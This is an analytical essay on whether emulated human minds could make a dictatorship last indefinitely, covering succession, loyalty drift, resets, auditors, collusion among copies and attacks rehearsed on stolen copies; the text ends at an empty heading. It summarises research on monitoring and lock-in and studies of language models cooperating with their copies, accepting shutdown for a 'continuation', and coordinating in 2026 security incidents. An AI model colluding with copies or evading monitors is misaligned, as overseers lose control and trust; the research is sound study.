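Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states followed primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. In others, the elite elected the new monarch, or the throne went to the dead monarch's next oldest brother, a rule known as agnatic seniority.

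| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Share whom domestic rivals deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same state, in case only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture. At any given time, the risk of deposition was still about 66 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. They concluded that a ruler is better off without a clear successor than with one close to his own age.

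Their study measures how securely each king held his throne, not what happened after he died. In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, Opalo (2020) quotes a later paper in which the same two researchers found that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war and that primogeniture reduced this risk. But primogeniture also regularly put children on the throne, and according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), their reigns nearly always began with political instability.

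### Three generations in North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case of totalitarian rule passing down a family. Kim Il Sung presented his son Kim Jong Il as his successor in 1980 and died in 1994. Soon afterward, a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps many more, but the regime survived. When Kim Jong Il died in 2011, his own son, Kim Jong Un, took over in his late twenties. Two years later, Kim Jong Un ordered the execution of his uncle, one of the most powerful men in the country. The state has now lasted 78 years, longer than the Soviet Union did.

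The Kims have kept the regime and most of its totalitarian character, although the state has tolerated a good deal of private trade since the famine. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, so seeing a freer country doesn't always destroy an heir's faith in the regime.

The readers whose comments Caplan discusses on Bet On It disagree about whether a dynasty helps. One suggests that a founder can pick and train an equally brutal son, which the Soviet system could not do. Another replies that brutality might skip a generation, and that the child of an extreme parent will probably be less extreme. Caplan largely agrees with the second reader. He expects hereditary dictators to be the least bloodthirsty and the most willing to give up power peacefully. This has not happened in North Korea so far, but the Kims are only one family, and a weaker grandson might have proved him right.

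### Living longer, screening the party or copying the ruler

Caplan wrote that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. This may be too confident, because a ruler who never dies of old age still faces every other danger, and for longer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied leaders since the Cold War who had ruled for at least twenty years. About 31 per cent died in office, but revolts removed 24 per cent and coups another 10 per cent. Suppose an unageing ruler has a 1 per cent chance of losing power each year. His chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and of lasting a thousand years about 1 in 23,000.

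An emulated ruler would be better protected than one who merely stopped ageing. Medicine can't save a ruler whose plane explodes, but an emulation's guards could restart him from the state they saved the night before, so an assassination would erase only a day of his memories. He would still need the loyal staff to deal with revolts and coups. Hanson also expects emulated minds to become less flexible as they accumulate experience, even though software doesn't wear out, so a ruler who ran continuously for centuries might become as rigid as a very old man.

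An unageing ruler would make the crown-prince problem worse. A human heir who waits for him will never rule, so waiting is worth nothing in the calculation above, and a selfish heir should try a coup whenever he has any chance of success. Ambitious lower-ranking officials would also have less to hope for. The ruler might therefore refuse to name an heir, which would leave his officials with no agreed successor if he were lost after all.

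A ruler could solve the succession problem by making a saved emulation of himself his heir. Officials would know who was going to take over, and the heir would be an adult with the ruler's own experience and values. Unlike a crown prince or a second running copy of the ruler, a stored emulation can't build a following or plot with generals, so the heir would be no danger while he waited. The children of extreme parents tend to be milder than their parents, but a copy would not be, because it starts with everything the ruler has inherited and learned.

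Genetic screening would act on the party instead of the ruler. Caplan notes that political orientation is partly genetic, and he expected that under such a policy a sceptic would soon have almost no chance of reaching the top. To illustrate how small that chance would have to be, suppose each leader reigns for 25 years, so that a thousand years includes forty successions. If each succession carries a 10 per cent risk of producing a reformer, the chance of avoiding reformers for the whole period is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent raises that chance to 67 per cent. But genes do not fully determine political views. Identical twins can disagree about politics, and one person's views can change, as Khrushchev's did between signing arrest lists and denouncing them.

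Caplan also suggested brain scans, which might reveal what an official believes now. If the party's rising members were emulations, examiners could also find out what each would do as leader. They could tell a copy of the candidate that the ruler had died and the Politburo had chosen him, give him plausible reports, and watch his first year in office. The test would not require him to know his own intentions beforehand, which matters because Gorbachev may not have known his. It would be much less informative about the fifth year, because by then the examiners would have to simulate how a whole country had responded to his decisions.

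The examiners would still need a reason to reject the reformer. Copies of a devoted believer would have one, though Caplan's cautious opportunists might not. The copies could also restrain a reformer who took power anyway. Bashar al-Asad began to free the press and release political prisoners after he succeeded his father in Syria in 2000. According to the article by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz that Madan carries, influential men from his father's time blocked the changes. An old guard normally dies within a generation, as Stalin's did, but copies could be restarted for as long as the believer's saved mind state existed. A regime might therefore stay totalitarian under a series of ordinary human rulers without ever copying one of them.

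### A ruler who changes his mind

A leader can abandon his policies during his lifetime. Lenin legalised private trade again in 1921, after his attempt to suppress it had helped ruin the economy. Deng had served Mao for decades, and in 1957 he helped run a campaign against supposed rightists that punished hundreds of thousands of people. Caplan suggests on Bet On It that Deng may have lost his revolutionary faith when Mao's Red Guards crippled his son. If Deng had been made immortal in 1980, the immortal leader would have been a reformer.

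The current ruler could block the obvious remedy, which is to restore an earlier version of him. A Deng saved in 1957 would know nothing of what later happened to his son. But the later Deng is in charge, and he believes that he has learned something since then. He would not want to hand over power to a younger self he now thinks mistaken, and he could order the old file destroyed.

A ruler could try to bind himself by telling his guards to replace him if he ever betrayed the revolution. In Svolik's account nobody can enforce a dictator's promises, and this would be a promise to himself. It would hold only if the guards were more loyal to the ruler as he was when he gave the order than to the ruler he had become. They would also have to tell a betrayal from a change of tactics. Lenin described his concession to private trade as a temporary retreat. When Stalin signed a pact in 1939 with Hitler,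 whom communists had been denouncing for years, guards with such orders might have replaced him.

A restored ruler would also be out of date. After thirty years in storage he would not know his ministers, his neighbours' weapons or the price of grain. His staff could brief him for a few months before he took over, and as an experienced politician he might catch up quickly. But whoever wrote the briefings would largely decide what he believed about the missing years. If his predecessor changed course because of something he learned, an honest briefing might well lead the restored ruler to do the same. Restoring an earlier copy works better when the cause was a personal misfortune, like the injury to Deng's son, because the briefing could leave it out, or reading about it might affect him less than living through it.

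An undying or restored ruler therefore protects against some changes of mind much better than others. He could return to his old opinions each time, but only by staying ignorant of whatever had disproved them, and the regime would suffer from the resulting mistakes.

### Whether the ruler would make way for his copy

The plan also depends on the cooperation of the biological ruler. Neuroscientists now map brains in fine detail by cutting dead tissue into very thin slices. If scanning a human brain required this too, a ruler would have to die to become an emulation. A ruler who shares Parfit's view of survival might accept this calmly, but one who thinks the emulation would be a different person would see it as killing himself for someone else's benefit.

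The ruler would probably put off being scanned. A scan on his deathbed might then capture a mind that illness had already damaged, and he would depend on the people around him to carry it out. In March 1953, Stalin's guards waited for hours before they dared to enter his room and found him on the floor after a stroke. Doctors did not reach him until the next day. The men who hoped to succeed him had little reason to hurry, and they would have had even less if prompt treatment had meant he would rule for ever.

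A ruler would find it much easier to accept a scan that left him unharmed. He could have it done at fifty, update it every year, and keep the emulation switched off until his death. He wouldn't have to believe that the emulation was him. Kings have generally wanted their sons to inherit, though nobody thought father and son were the same person, and a ruler who cares about his revolution or reputation has similar reasons to prefer a copy who shares his aims. A ruler who cares about neither might not bother, and his regime would then face an ordinary succession.

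Succession would be harder if the ruler declined slowly. Old rulers seldom admit that they have become unfit, and this one would have to give way to a sharper emulation who remembered being president and considered the office his own. Nazarbayev kept an important post when he retired and lost it within three years. A biological ruler who retired in favour of his emulation could expect at least as much suspicion, because the emulation would remember how he had dealt with predecessors who might return. He would do better to stay in office until he died, even if the state lacked direction during his last ten years.

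The president's guards would then have to accept his emulation too. They are copies of a police captain who is devoted to him, and they might regard the emulation as his rightful continuation or as an impostor. He could find out while he was still alive by telling some of the copies that he had died and introducing them to his emulation. If they refused to obey it, he would have to look for another captain or persuade this one beforehand that the emulation would still be him.

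## Whether copies stay loyal as they learn and work

The examiners test the police captain's saved state, but a working copy's state changes within seconds. In Sandberg and Bostrom's rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), every letter the copy reads is an input I that changes her state x. Her memories and loyalty are both part of x, and the equation does not separate them. She can't do useful work without learning, and nobody can promise the ruler that what she learns won't affect her loyalty.

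Storing the captain safely is easier than keeping the captain loyal. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) discuss how an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years. They write mainly about artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but they think much of the discussion also applies to modified emulations. Error-correcting codes can keep a digital file intact almost indefinitely. But they only guard against faulty storage and computation, and a mind that runs correctly can still come to disloyal conclusions.

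### Values, beliefs and resentment

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and mourned Stalin in 1953, and the state gave him its highest honours. By the late 1950s he had calculated how many people the fallout from nuclear tests would eventually kill and was pressing to end the tests. In 1968 his essay calling for intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and the government took him off secret work.

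Perhaps Sakharov came to care more about strangers than he had at 27, which would be a change of values. Or perhaps he had always cared about them, and only his beliefs changed as he learned more about fallout and the men in charge. He may also have felt some resentment after Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues in 1961 for objecting to new tests.

Fatigue and resentment are the easiest of these changes for a ruler to deal with, because a rest may cure them and a fresh copy starts without them. According to Finnveden and colleagues, human goals also change with bodily conditions such as hunger, with age, under social pressure, and in response to new information or arguments. Whoever runs an emulation can decide whether she feels hungry and whom she talks to, but would find it much harder to keep information from her, because her job consists of handling it.

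A copy may stay devoted to the president even as her beliefs change. She might arrest a popular general because she wrongly thinks the president would want it, and he can prevent this by giving clearer instructions. A worse case is a copy who admires the president for ending a civil war, then finds a file showing that he started it and concludes that he doesn't deserve her loyalty. Resetting her erases what she learned, but the next copy to open the file will probably react the same way.

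The examiners could find out what happened by telling a fresh copy about the file. If she also turns against the president, the captain's loyalty always depended on her not knowing, and the original tests missed this. If the fresh copy stays loyal, something else in the first copy's experience has changed her. Finnveden and colleagues propose a similar check, in which a less-informed version of a mind hears an accurate summary of what the better-informed version now wants and judges whether that breaks a rule she never wanted broken. They would also give several copies the same evidence in different orders. If the copies reach different verdicts, the order of the evidence has affected their judgment.

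### Hanson's objections to shared values

Shulman proposes limiting drift by giving copies lives too short for them to change much. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, raises several objections, mostly about whether superorganisms would take over a competitive economy. Some of the objections apply more strongly than others to a dictator's staff.

Hanson observes that evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty on a small scale, as in a single brain or a team, and much less across a species or a nation. He infers that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow. But no nation could create ten thousand officials by copying one mind. Multicellular life, which Shulman mentions as an earlier case of cooperation, is a better precedent for his argument. The trillions of cells in a human body cooperate partly because they all descend from one cell, and each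 generation starts again from one cell, much as copies start again from a saved state. Even so, some cells mutate and cause cancer within a single lifetime.

Hanson also argues that it might be expensive to detect and remove the differences in values that arise as parts of a large system adapt to local conditions. Resets avoid most of this expense, because the government deletes every copy on schedule whether or not she has changed. The objection therefore applies only to copies that the government needs to keep.

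Hanson's point about adaptation is stronger. If every worker is a brief copy of one central emulation, that emulation has to be tolerable at every job, and she may be much worse at each than a specialist would be. Specialists could learn more, but there may be no easy way to merge their minds afterwards. A copy who has discovered how to stop smuggling at a border post can write a report about it before she is deleted, but she can't pass on the knack for spotting nervous drivers that she acquired there. Hanson expects this to reduce innovation greatly. He is probably right, though a ruler with no serious rivals might accept a police force that doesn't improve as long as it is safe.

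Hanson also doubts that a large mind's values can be separated from its other parts. Shulman seems to have come around to a similar view, since he wrote with Finnveden and Riedel that humans appear to store their values in many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. This counts mainly against trying to repair a copy who has changed. It does not weaken the case for resets, which restore the whole mind at once.

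He is also right that people can share values perfectly and still coordinate badly. Ordinary armies handle this with orders and a chain of command, which a dictator would also have. In a later addition to his post, Hanson allows that many copies of one intensively trained worker would coordinate "a bit better" because they share values, though he sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. A palace guard is small, so even slightly better coordination might give the ruler what he wants there.

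His last worry is that making human minds more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because evolution has already fitted them for loyal teams. But those teams served people's own interests and those of their relatives. Evolution never selected for devotion to a distant president, so there may be room to increase that kind of loyalty without such a loss. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan regarded the Soviet nuclear scientists as a powerful example of productive work without freedom, though he conceded that Soviet slaves were normally unproductive. The case of Sakharov, one of the ablest of those scientists, suggests that the state could get brilliant work from such people for many years but could not count on keeping them loyal.

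### Which posts a short-lived copy can fill

Hanson accepts that short-lived copies would be useful. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, describes the "spurs" he expects emulations to create, which might last only a couple of subjective hours and end once they finish a task. A ruler would have to work out how much of his government could consist of spurs.

Whether copies stay loyal depends on how long a copy needs to learn her post compared with how long she lives. If the briefing takes time b and her life lasts L, she spends b/L of her life learning. A guard already has most of her skills in the saved state, so she may need only an hour's briefing in a 24-hour life, or about 4 per cent. A minister who needs six months to learn the post, and whom the government resets every year, loses half her life to learning. To reduce that to 10 per cent, she would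 have to live for five years, which would give her plenty of time to become disloyal.

The government could train the next minister while the present one served, so the post would never be empty even though training took half of each copy's working life. This would require running one more copy. Shulman also expects that emulations could be sped up, so six months of reading might take a few days.

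However, some of a minister's knowledge is not in any file, such as which governor exaggerates and which general holds a grudge. She learns this by dealing with them over months or years, and she can't speed this up if they are human. After each reset, they would know her much better than she knew them. A governor who had promised January's minister a thousand recruits could tell her successor that he had promised five hundred.

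So copies working as guards, camera operators and clerks who read intercepted letters could live for only a day. Interrogators are a borderline case, because some prisoners talk only to someone they have known for weeks. Ministers, generals, provincial governors and security chiefs would have to serve for much longer, and coups usually come from people in such positions, like the colleagues who removed Khrushchev.

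Short-lived guards would still offer some protection, because a disloyal minister needs someone to arrest the ruler. But a guard with a one-day memory knows only what was in the saved state and what her superiors tell her. The security chief could write in the morning briefing that the ruler died in the night and that the man in his bedroom is an impostor. A human guard might remember that the chief has been nervous lately and has replaced half the staff, but the copy could not. The ruler would therefore have to control the briefings himself or store standing instructions in the saved state.

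### Several trained saved states

To deal with long training, Shulman proposes saving the emulation again after she has learned the job. The ruler would then have several saved states of the captain, perhaps one trained as a treasurer and another as a general, and would start copies from whichever he needed. The examiners would have to retest each saved state, because she may have changed during six months at the treasury. Finnveden and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it the required skill, then testing the result.

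The ruler could also start with someone who already knows the work. According to Reason, Hanson expects owners to copy emulations when they are most productive, at a subjective age of around 50, and to copy especially successful teams whole. A ruler might copy an entire cabinet this way. The ministers would keep their knowledge of one another, but also any alliances they had formed.

A trained state soon goes out of date. Suppose a copy needs two days of catching up for each month since her state was saved. After one year she needs 24 days, which is tolerable, but after ten years she needs 240 days, which is longer than the original training.

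The government could avoid the delay by saving the serving minister every year and starting the next copy from that state. But this would save any drift along with her experience. If each year brings a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous change, the chance of at least one in thirty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. If retesting catches nine out of ten such changes, the chance that at least one goes undetected is about 6 per cent. Starting each copy from the original captain would prevent drift from building up, but after thirty years a new copy would have to catch up on three decades of events as well as learn the job.

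All this assumes that a brain can learn a profession without its attachments changing much, or that a test soon afterwards will detect any change. Neuroscientists don't know whether either is true. People who spend years as soldiers or lawyers seem to change in outlook as well as skill.

### Loyal copies as auditors

The government could instead leave a minister in her post for years and assign loyal copies to watch her. Finnveden and colleagues favour supervisors who know less than the person they supervise, because such supervisors have had less opportunity to drift. A fresh copy of the captain could not judge every budget decision, but she could block an order to move tanks towards the palace. Finnveden and colleagues would also use several systems for the same task, so that a single system that had drifted at random could not act alone. They compare this to the military rule that launching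 a nuclear weapon requires two operators.

An auditor who knows little about the minister's work is protected from whatever might change her mind, but she is also a poor judge of the minister's decisions. Finnveden and colleagues note that a good decision can easily sound terrible in summary. An auditor who objected to everything that sounded suspicious would stop the ministry from working, so she would probably learn to accept the minister's explanations. If she instead studied a case until she understood it, she would have read whatever changed the minister's mind, and it might change hers too.

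One partial solution would be to monitor the parts of the minister's brain that reveal her goals. The auditor could then notice a change without learning the reasons for it. If a few testers suspected that the rest had changed too, the government could reset everyone involved. But even if neuroscientists could recognise loyalty in the captain's saved state, nobody knows whether they could still recognise it after years of learning had altered the connections around it.

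Behavioural tests would be more practical. Finnveden and colleagues worry that some inputs, such as many years of experience, are too hard to simulate, and that a disloyal system might misbehave only when it met them. But examiners would not have to simulate a serving minister's past, because she has lived it. They could save her current state and test a copy of it with a staged plot, simulating only the events after the save. As with a candidate for the leadership, they would learn less about what she might do several years later.

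### Editing a copy or censoring what she reads

The ruler would do even better if he could keep everything a minister had learned and remove only her disloyalty. This assumes that the brain stores the two separately enough for someone to change one without changing the other. Hanson gives reasons to doubt this in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*. Brain tissue takes up space and energy, so evolution could not keep adding new, self-contained parts the way a programmer does. It had to keep reorganising existing parts, which produced a "big tangled package" that does not separate learning from doing or memory from processing.

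Hanson cites no neuroscience for this, and even a generally tangled brain might have a few places where a small change would restore loyalty. If he is right, though, erasing a minister's disgust at a massacre might also erase what she learned about the province where it happened. The examiners could try thousands of edits on copies of her without understanding why any of them worked. If Shulman is right that most alterations do damage, they would discard nearly all the results. They might also think an edit had succeeded when it had only made the minister better at hiding her disgust.

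Censorship requires much less knowledge of the brain. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could identify the arguments that cause trouble and keep its systems from encountering them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. Totalitarian governments already censor what their subjects read, but they can't easily censor the head of the secret police, whose job is to know what dissidents think. The ruler could have copies that run for only a day read the dissidents' writings, and give the head of the secret police only their summaries. She would then be less likely to turn disloyal, but she would understand the opposition less well than a human secret policeman does.

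Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution using such methods could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. This judgement mainly concerns AI systems that their makers could design to be easy to inspect. They say emulations pose particular problems because humans have partly self-regarding goals and their values drift unnecessarily, but they think strong institutional control might compensate. A dictator would have that kind of control over his copies but would have to exercise it through other copies or people.

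### How much loyalty is enough

A ruler can stay in power without perfect loyalty, as long as he prevents too many of his servants from turning against him at the same time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many human regimes have been quite stable even though their staff were far from sharing the institution's goals.

Suppose that 100 copies guard the palace each day, that a coup would need 20 of them, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of turning before the evening reset. If they turn independently of one another, then even with guards this unreliable, the chance that at least 20 turn on the same day is only about 1 in 10 million. In a thousand years of daily resets, the chance that this ever happens is about 4 per cent. Without resets, disloyal guards would accumulate, and about half would have turned within two weeks.

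The senior posts are more dangerous because there are fewer of them. Suppose any three of five long-serving ministers and generals could remove the ruler, and he replaces all five with fresh copies once a year. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning against him during the year, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9 per cent a year, or 23 per cent over thirty years. If retesting and audits cut the individual risk to 2 per cent, the thirty-year risk falls to about 0.2 per cent. So moderately good control of drift may be enough, even in posts that short-lived copies can't fill.

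These calculations depend heavily on the guards acting independently, which is doubtful for copies of one mind. If all 100 guards react to the same news in the same way, the chance of a successful coup in the first example is 5 per cent every day.

The number of disloyal copies a ruler can tolerate also depends on what they might do. A refusal to obey is serious only if many soldiers join it, but one guard could shoot the ruler, and one technician could smuggle out a saved state. The ruler might survive the shooting as a backup emulation, but he couldn't undo the theft.

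Milder changes could matter to a totalitarian ruler without threatening his position. After five years of reading reports from the labour camps, a minister might still be devoted to the president but send fewer people there. An auditor looking for signs of a coup would find nothing wrong. To catch this change, the president would need auditors who checked the minister's policies as well as her loyalty.

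## Conflict among copies, shared weaknesses and control of the saved state

Two copies can come into conflict even if neither has changed since the government started them. Philosophers call an aim agent-neutral if it concerns the state of the world, like the survival of the revolution, and agent-relative if it concerns the person who holds it. A ruler's wish to be president is agent-relative, so copies of him with the same wish each want the presidency for themselves.

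### Ten copies of one ruler

Suppose a president doesn't trust the governors of his ten provinces. One morning he has himself scanned without harm, starts ten copies from the saved state and makes each the governor of a province. He remains president in the capital. All eleven agree about taxes, the opposition and which generals are dangerous. But they also all remember being president that morning, and the ten copies have just learned that they are now governors.

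The copies' shared memories would help keep the peace at first. Rulers often go to war because one side has bluffed or misjudged the other, and it is hard to bluff someone who knows how you behave when you are weak. But each governor also remembers every promise the president has broken, so he knows how little the other copies' promises are worth. The shared knowledge also goes out of date. After a year, the governor of a border province may have troops the others don't know about.

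The president could settle the terms before he is copied. He can't favour any one copy because none exists yet, so he has some reason to choose terms he could accept as governor of the worst province. He might decide that the man in the capital keeps the presidency for life and that the governors draw lots for it when he dies. They would need lots because ten identical men considering the same arguments will all claim the office or all decline it.

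Human rivals rarely have such a good chance to agree, because they already know which of them is strongest. But once the copies are running, one governor has the poorest province, and later nine of them lose the draw. Nobody can enforce the agreement against them, just as nobody can enforce a dictator's promises to his allies. The agreement might hold as long as the others could easily see a breach and would unite against it. It would be safer if copies of the police captain garrisoned every province and obeyed only the man in the capital.

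### Reasoning as one's twin

A governor who is thinking of attacking his neighbour could reason that the neighbour, who thinks just as he does, is probably considering the same thing. Suppose each gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. A governor who treats his neighbour's choice as fixed will always do better by attacking. But suppose he thinks that, if he decides to attack, there is a probability b that his neighbour will decide the same, and that otherwise his neighbour will stay peaceful. Attacking is then worth

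b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b,

which is less than 3 if b is above 0.5. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one governor's decision doesn't cause the other's. Evidential decision theory accepts it and causal decision theory rejects it.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, worked out a general version for symmetric games, in which all the players face the same choices and payoffs. If players reason this way and are exact copies, so that b = 1, the only stable outcome is the best plan they could all follow together. The guarantee weakens as they become less alike or more numerous. With n players, each may end up worse off than under the best common plan by as much as

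R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where R is the difference between his best and worst possible results. At b = 0.95, this limit is 5 per cent of R for two governors but 37 per cent for ten. The actual loss could be much smaller.

Kundu and colleagues also told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a game like the one above. Six always chose the equivalent of attacking at 0 per cent similarity and of keeping the peace at 100 per cent. One attacked at every level, even when told the players were identical, and another was most peaceful at 80 per cent. The models cooperated much less reliably in a game with more than two players. These results suggest that knowing they are alike doesn't necessarily make minds cooperate, though language models are not emulated politicians.

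The reasoning also fails if the governors aren't in the same position. A governor who hears a day before the others that the president has had a stroke can act first. If he knows that they have already sent their troops to the border, he can't infer anything more about their decisions from his own. In a struggle over a single office, somebody will usually have such an advantage.

The reason copies cooperate also matters. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that a copy who cares about the group for its own sake should keep helping when its interests conflict with another copy's, while one who helps only because they share goals should stop. They tested language models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to keep running. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would receive 10,000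 credits, but almost never did so for its "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 accepted shutdown for nearly any other model. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can greatly alter such behaviour. If emulations were at all similar, a president might improve relations among his governors by changing how they think of one another.

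A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your clone wants to kill you because you assumed too much*, argues that people who expect to fight their clone define the self too narrowly. This may be true of many people, but someone who has spent his life removing rivals is unlikely to take the broader view. Hanson expects copies of the same person to trust each other more than identical twins do today and to avoid competing in order to stay united, but the president's ten governors could hardly avoid competing with each other.

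The captain's copies would have much less to compete for, but they might still disagree about which of them gets deleted. The reviewer for Reason doubts that copies would accept being ended as calmly as Hanson expects, and sees their resistance as a "huge potential source of conflict". If two copies of the captain learn that the government will keep only one of them, each may hope to be the one kept. Rivalry is therefore a serious danger to a ruler who copies himself, but probably a minor one if he copies a devoted servant.

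### Twenty commanders and one coup

The captain's copies are more dangerous because they might all turn against the president at once. Suppose that 20 commanders hold the important posts, that each has a 5 per cent chance of turning against him in a given year, and that a coup needs eight of them. On average, one commander turns each year, whether they are separate people or copies. If they turn independently, the chance that at least eight turn in the same year is about 3 in a million. If they are copies who all respond alike, either all 20 turn or none do, so the chance of a coup is 5 per cent.

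The first figure is far too low for real human commanders, who hear the same news and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that one year in 20 brings a crisis, such as a lost war, in which each commander has a 25 per cent chance of turning. In other years the chance is about 4 per cent, which keeps the average at 5 per cent. A coup then has about a 10 per cent chance in a crisis year and almost none in other years, or about 0.5 per cent a year overall. If each commander's chance rises to 40 per cent in a crisis, and falls in other years to keep the same average, the overall chance of a coup is about 3 per cent a year, which is not much better than with the copies.

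The second figure is too high for real copies, who have different experiences once they start work. If four of the five percentage points come from a weakness in the mind they share and one from what happens to each copy at her own post, the chance of a coup falls to about 4 per cent. That is roughly the risk from the shared weakness alone, because individual changes of heart will almost never add up to eight.

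The quality of the examiners' tests may matter more than either correction. If testing has reduced the captain's chance of turning to 1 in 1,000, the coup risk is only 0.1 per cent even with identical copies, lower than either estimate for humans in the crisis example. Repeated tests might achieve this, though not against a careful traitor or a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

If all the copies turned against the president, he would have no loyal commanders left. Eight human plotters have to find one another without being caught, and they still have to deal with the twelve colleagues who haven't joined them. Copies might not need to meet, because each could infer that if she has decided to act, the others have too. The reasoning that might keep the governors at peace could therefore also lead all the president's guards to rebel at the same time. Perrault and Wilder raise a similar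 possibility about AI agents that acted together in security incidents in 2026. They suggest that very similar agents may be able to guess where the others will look for messages.

Even a single defection would alarm the president. In the thought experiment *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson supposes that people live in groups of copies and that a few copies of one person run away. All the copies of that person's spouse might then worry that their own partners would leave too. In the example above, if one commander defects, there is an 80 per cent chance that the cause is something she shares with the other 19. The president might feel that he had to withdraw them all, so a rival who could fake one defection might persuade him to dismiss loyal commanders. Unlike a ruler with human officers, however, he can look for the cause by testing fresh copies, and a remedy that works on one should work on them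 all.

### Attacks rehearsed on a stolen copy

Finnveden and colleagues note that extra copies of a file protect it very well against random damage, but only if the errors are independent. If a meteor hits a computer, it destroys every copy stored there. An institution can guard against this by keeping copies all over the world. The remaining dangers are then global catastrophes and intelligent attackers. Spreading the captain's copies around the country gives little protection against an attacker who knows how to manipulate her.

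An enemy with a smuggled copy of her saved state could practise on her as often as he liked. The computer scientist Paul Christiano describes this kind of attack in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), an essay on how emulated people might protect themselves from abuse. He points out that even a person who is cautious in nearly every situation is in danger, because the attacker only needs to find one situation in which she isn't cautious.

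Suppose each message from an enemy has a one in a million chance of persuading the captain to open a gate. A spy who tries one on a human guard will almost certainly fail, and the guard may arrest him. An enemy who tries a billion messages on stolen copies can expect about a thousand to work, and he can then send the best of them to every gate in the country in the same minute. Ordinary software already has this weakness. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

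Resets would make the enemy's task easier. He has practised his message on Monday's saved state, and every morning the government puts a fresh copy of that same state at the gate. A guard who had served for a month would have changed somewhat, so the message might no longer work on her. The president could make the copies less predictable by briefing each one differently and replacing the saved state often. But he might not know he needed to, because the enemy could have copied the file without removing the original.

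Christiano proposes a technical defence in which cryptography would let a thief run the person's program but not read or alter it. A small tamper-resistant chip would number and sign each input, and the program would not continue without the next number in the series, so nobody could rewind the person and try again. The strongest form of this encryption would slow the program by a factor of roughly ten billion. Christiano would not be surprised if better methods reduced that factor to two, but he also finds 10,000 quite plausible.

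Even a cheap version would not suit a dictatorship very well, because the examiners have to rewind the captain to test and reset her. Someone would need the authority to approve each rewind, and anyone who took over that authority could rehearse attacks as before. The scheme also needs someone to make and look after the chip. Christiano writes that its critical ingredient is "me trusting someone on the outside".

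### Who can start and delete the copies

Somebody has to store the saved states, run the computers, supply the electricity and decide which copies to start. These custodians would have much of the power that palace guards once had. In AD 193, the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, killed the emperor Pertinax and sold his office to the highest bidder. The Guard had several thousand soldiers, but a few technicians might do the same by replacing the captain's file with that of someone loyal to them.

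The custodians could also bring down the president by doing nothing. Human guards are still there after a power cut, but if the government deletes its copied guards every evening, the president will have none the next day unless somebody starts new ones.

Permission to start copies would be a source of power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop them from winning elections by creating the most voters. One solution would be to make each person share his vote with his copies. A dictator doesn't have to worry about votes, but an official with permission to start copies could fill a ministry with copies loyal to himself. The dictator would therefore need to control the number of copies as well as their quality.

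Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risks of emulation depend a good deal on computer security. They thought the technology would be comparatively safe if people could enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time was easy to steal. A dictator who relied on copies would face the same uncertainty about the security of his own government's computers.

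The president could try to solve the problem by making the custodians copies too. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AI systems aligned with a regime's goals replaced the human supporters it depends on, those supporters could no longer overthrow it or let others do so. In the captain's case, one of her copies would guard the saved state and start the next day's copies, including her own replacement. She would first check the file's digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. Each loyal copy would start the next, indefinitely, so the president might not need an endless series of guards, each watching the one before.

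This might work eventually, but it has several weaknesses. A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the one the examiners approved, but they may have been wrong to approve it. The copy also sees the fingerprint only through the computer she runs on, so a technician who controlled that computer could show her a false one. To exclude such people, loyal copies would have to make the chips, run the power stations and repair the machines themselves, but humans would probably do much of this work in the early years. In the LessWrong discussion of *Secure homes for digital people*, one participant expects that most digital people will be at the mercy of whoever controls their infrastructure, and that trust will protect them more often than cryptography does.

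The president would still be vulnerable if he kept the keys to the saved states himself. He couldn't guard them while he slept, and he couldn't check the files without equipment that somebody else built. If he told nobody the keys, nobody could restart his guards after he died, but if he told his heir, the heir could start an army without him. An emulated president would be even more vulnerable, because whoever ran his computer could pause him for a week and hide this by saying he was resting.

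### Divided custody, several originals and mutual inspection

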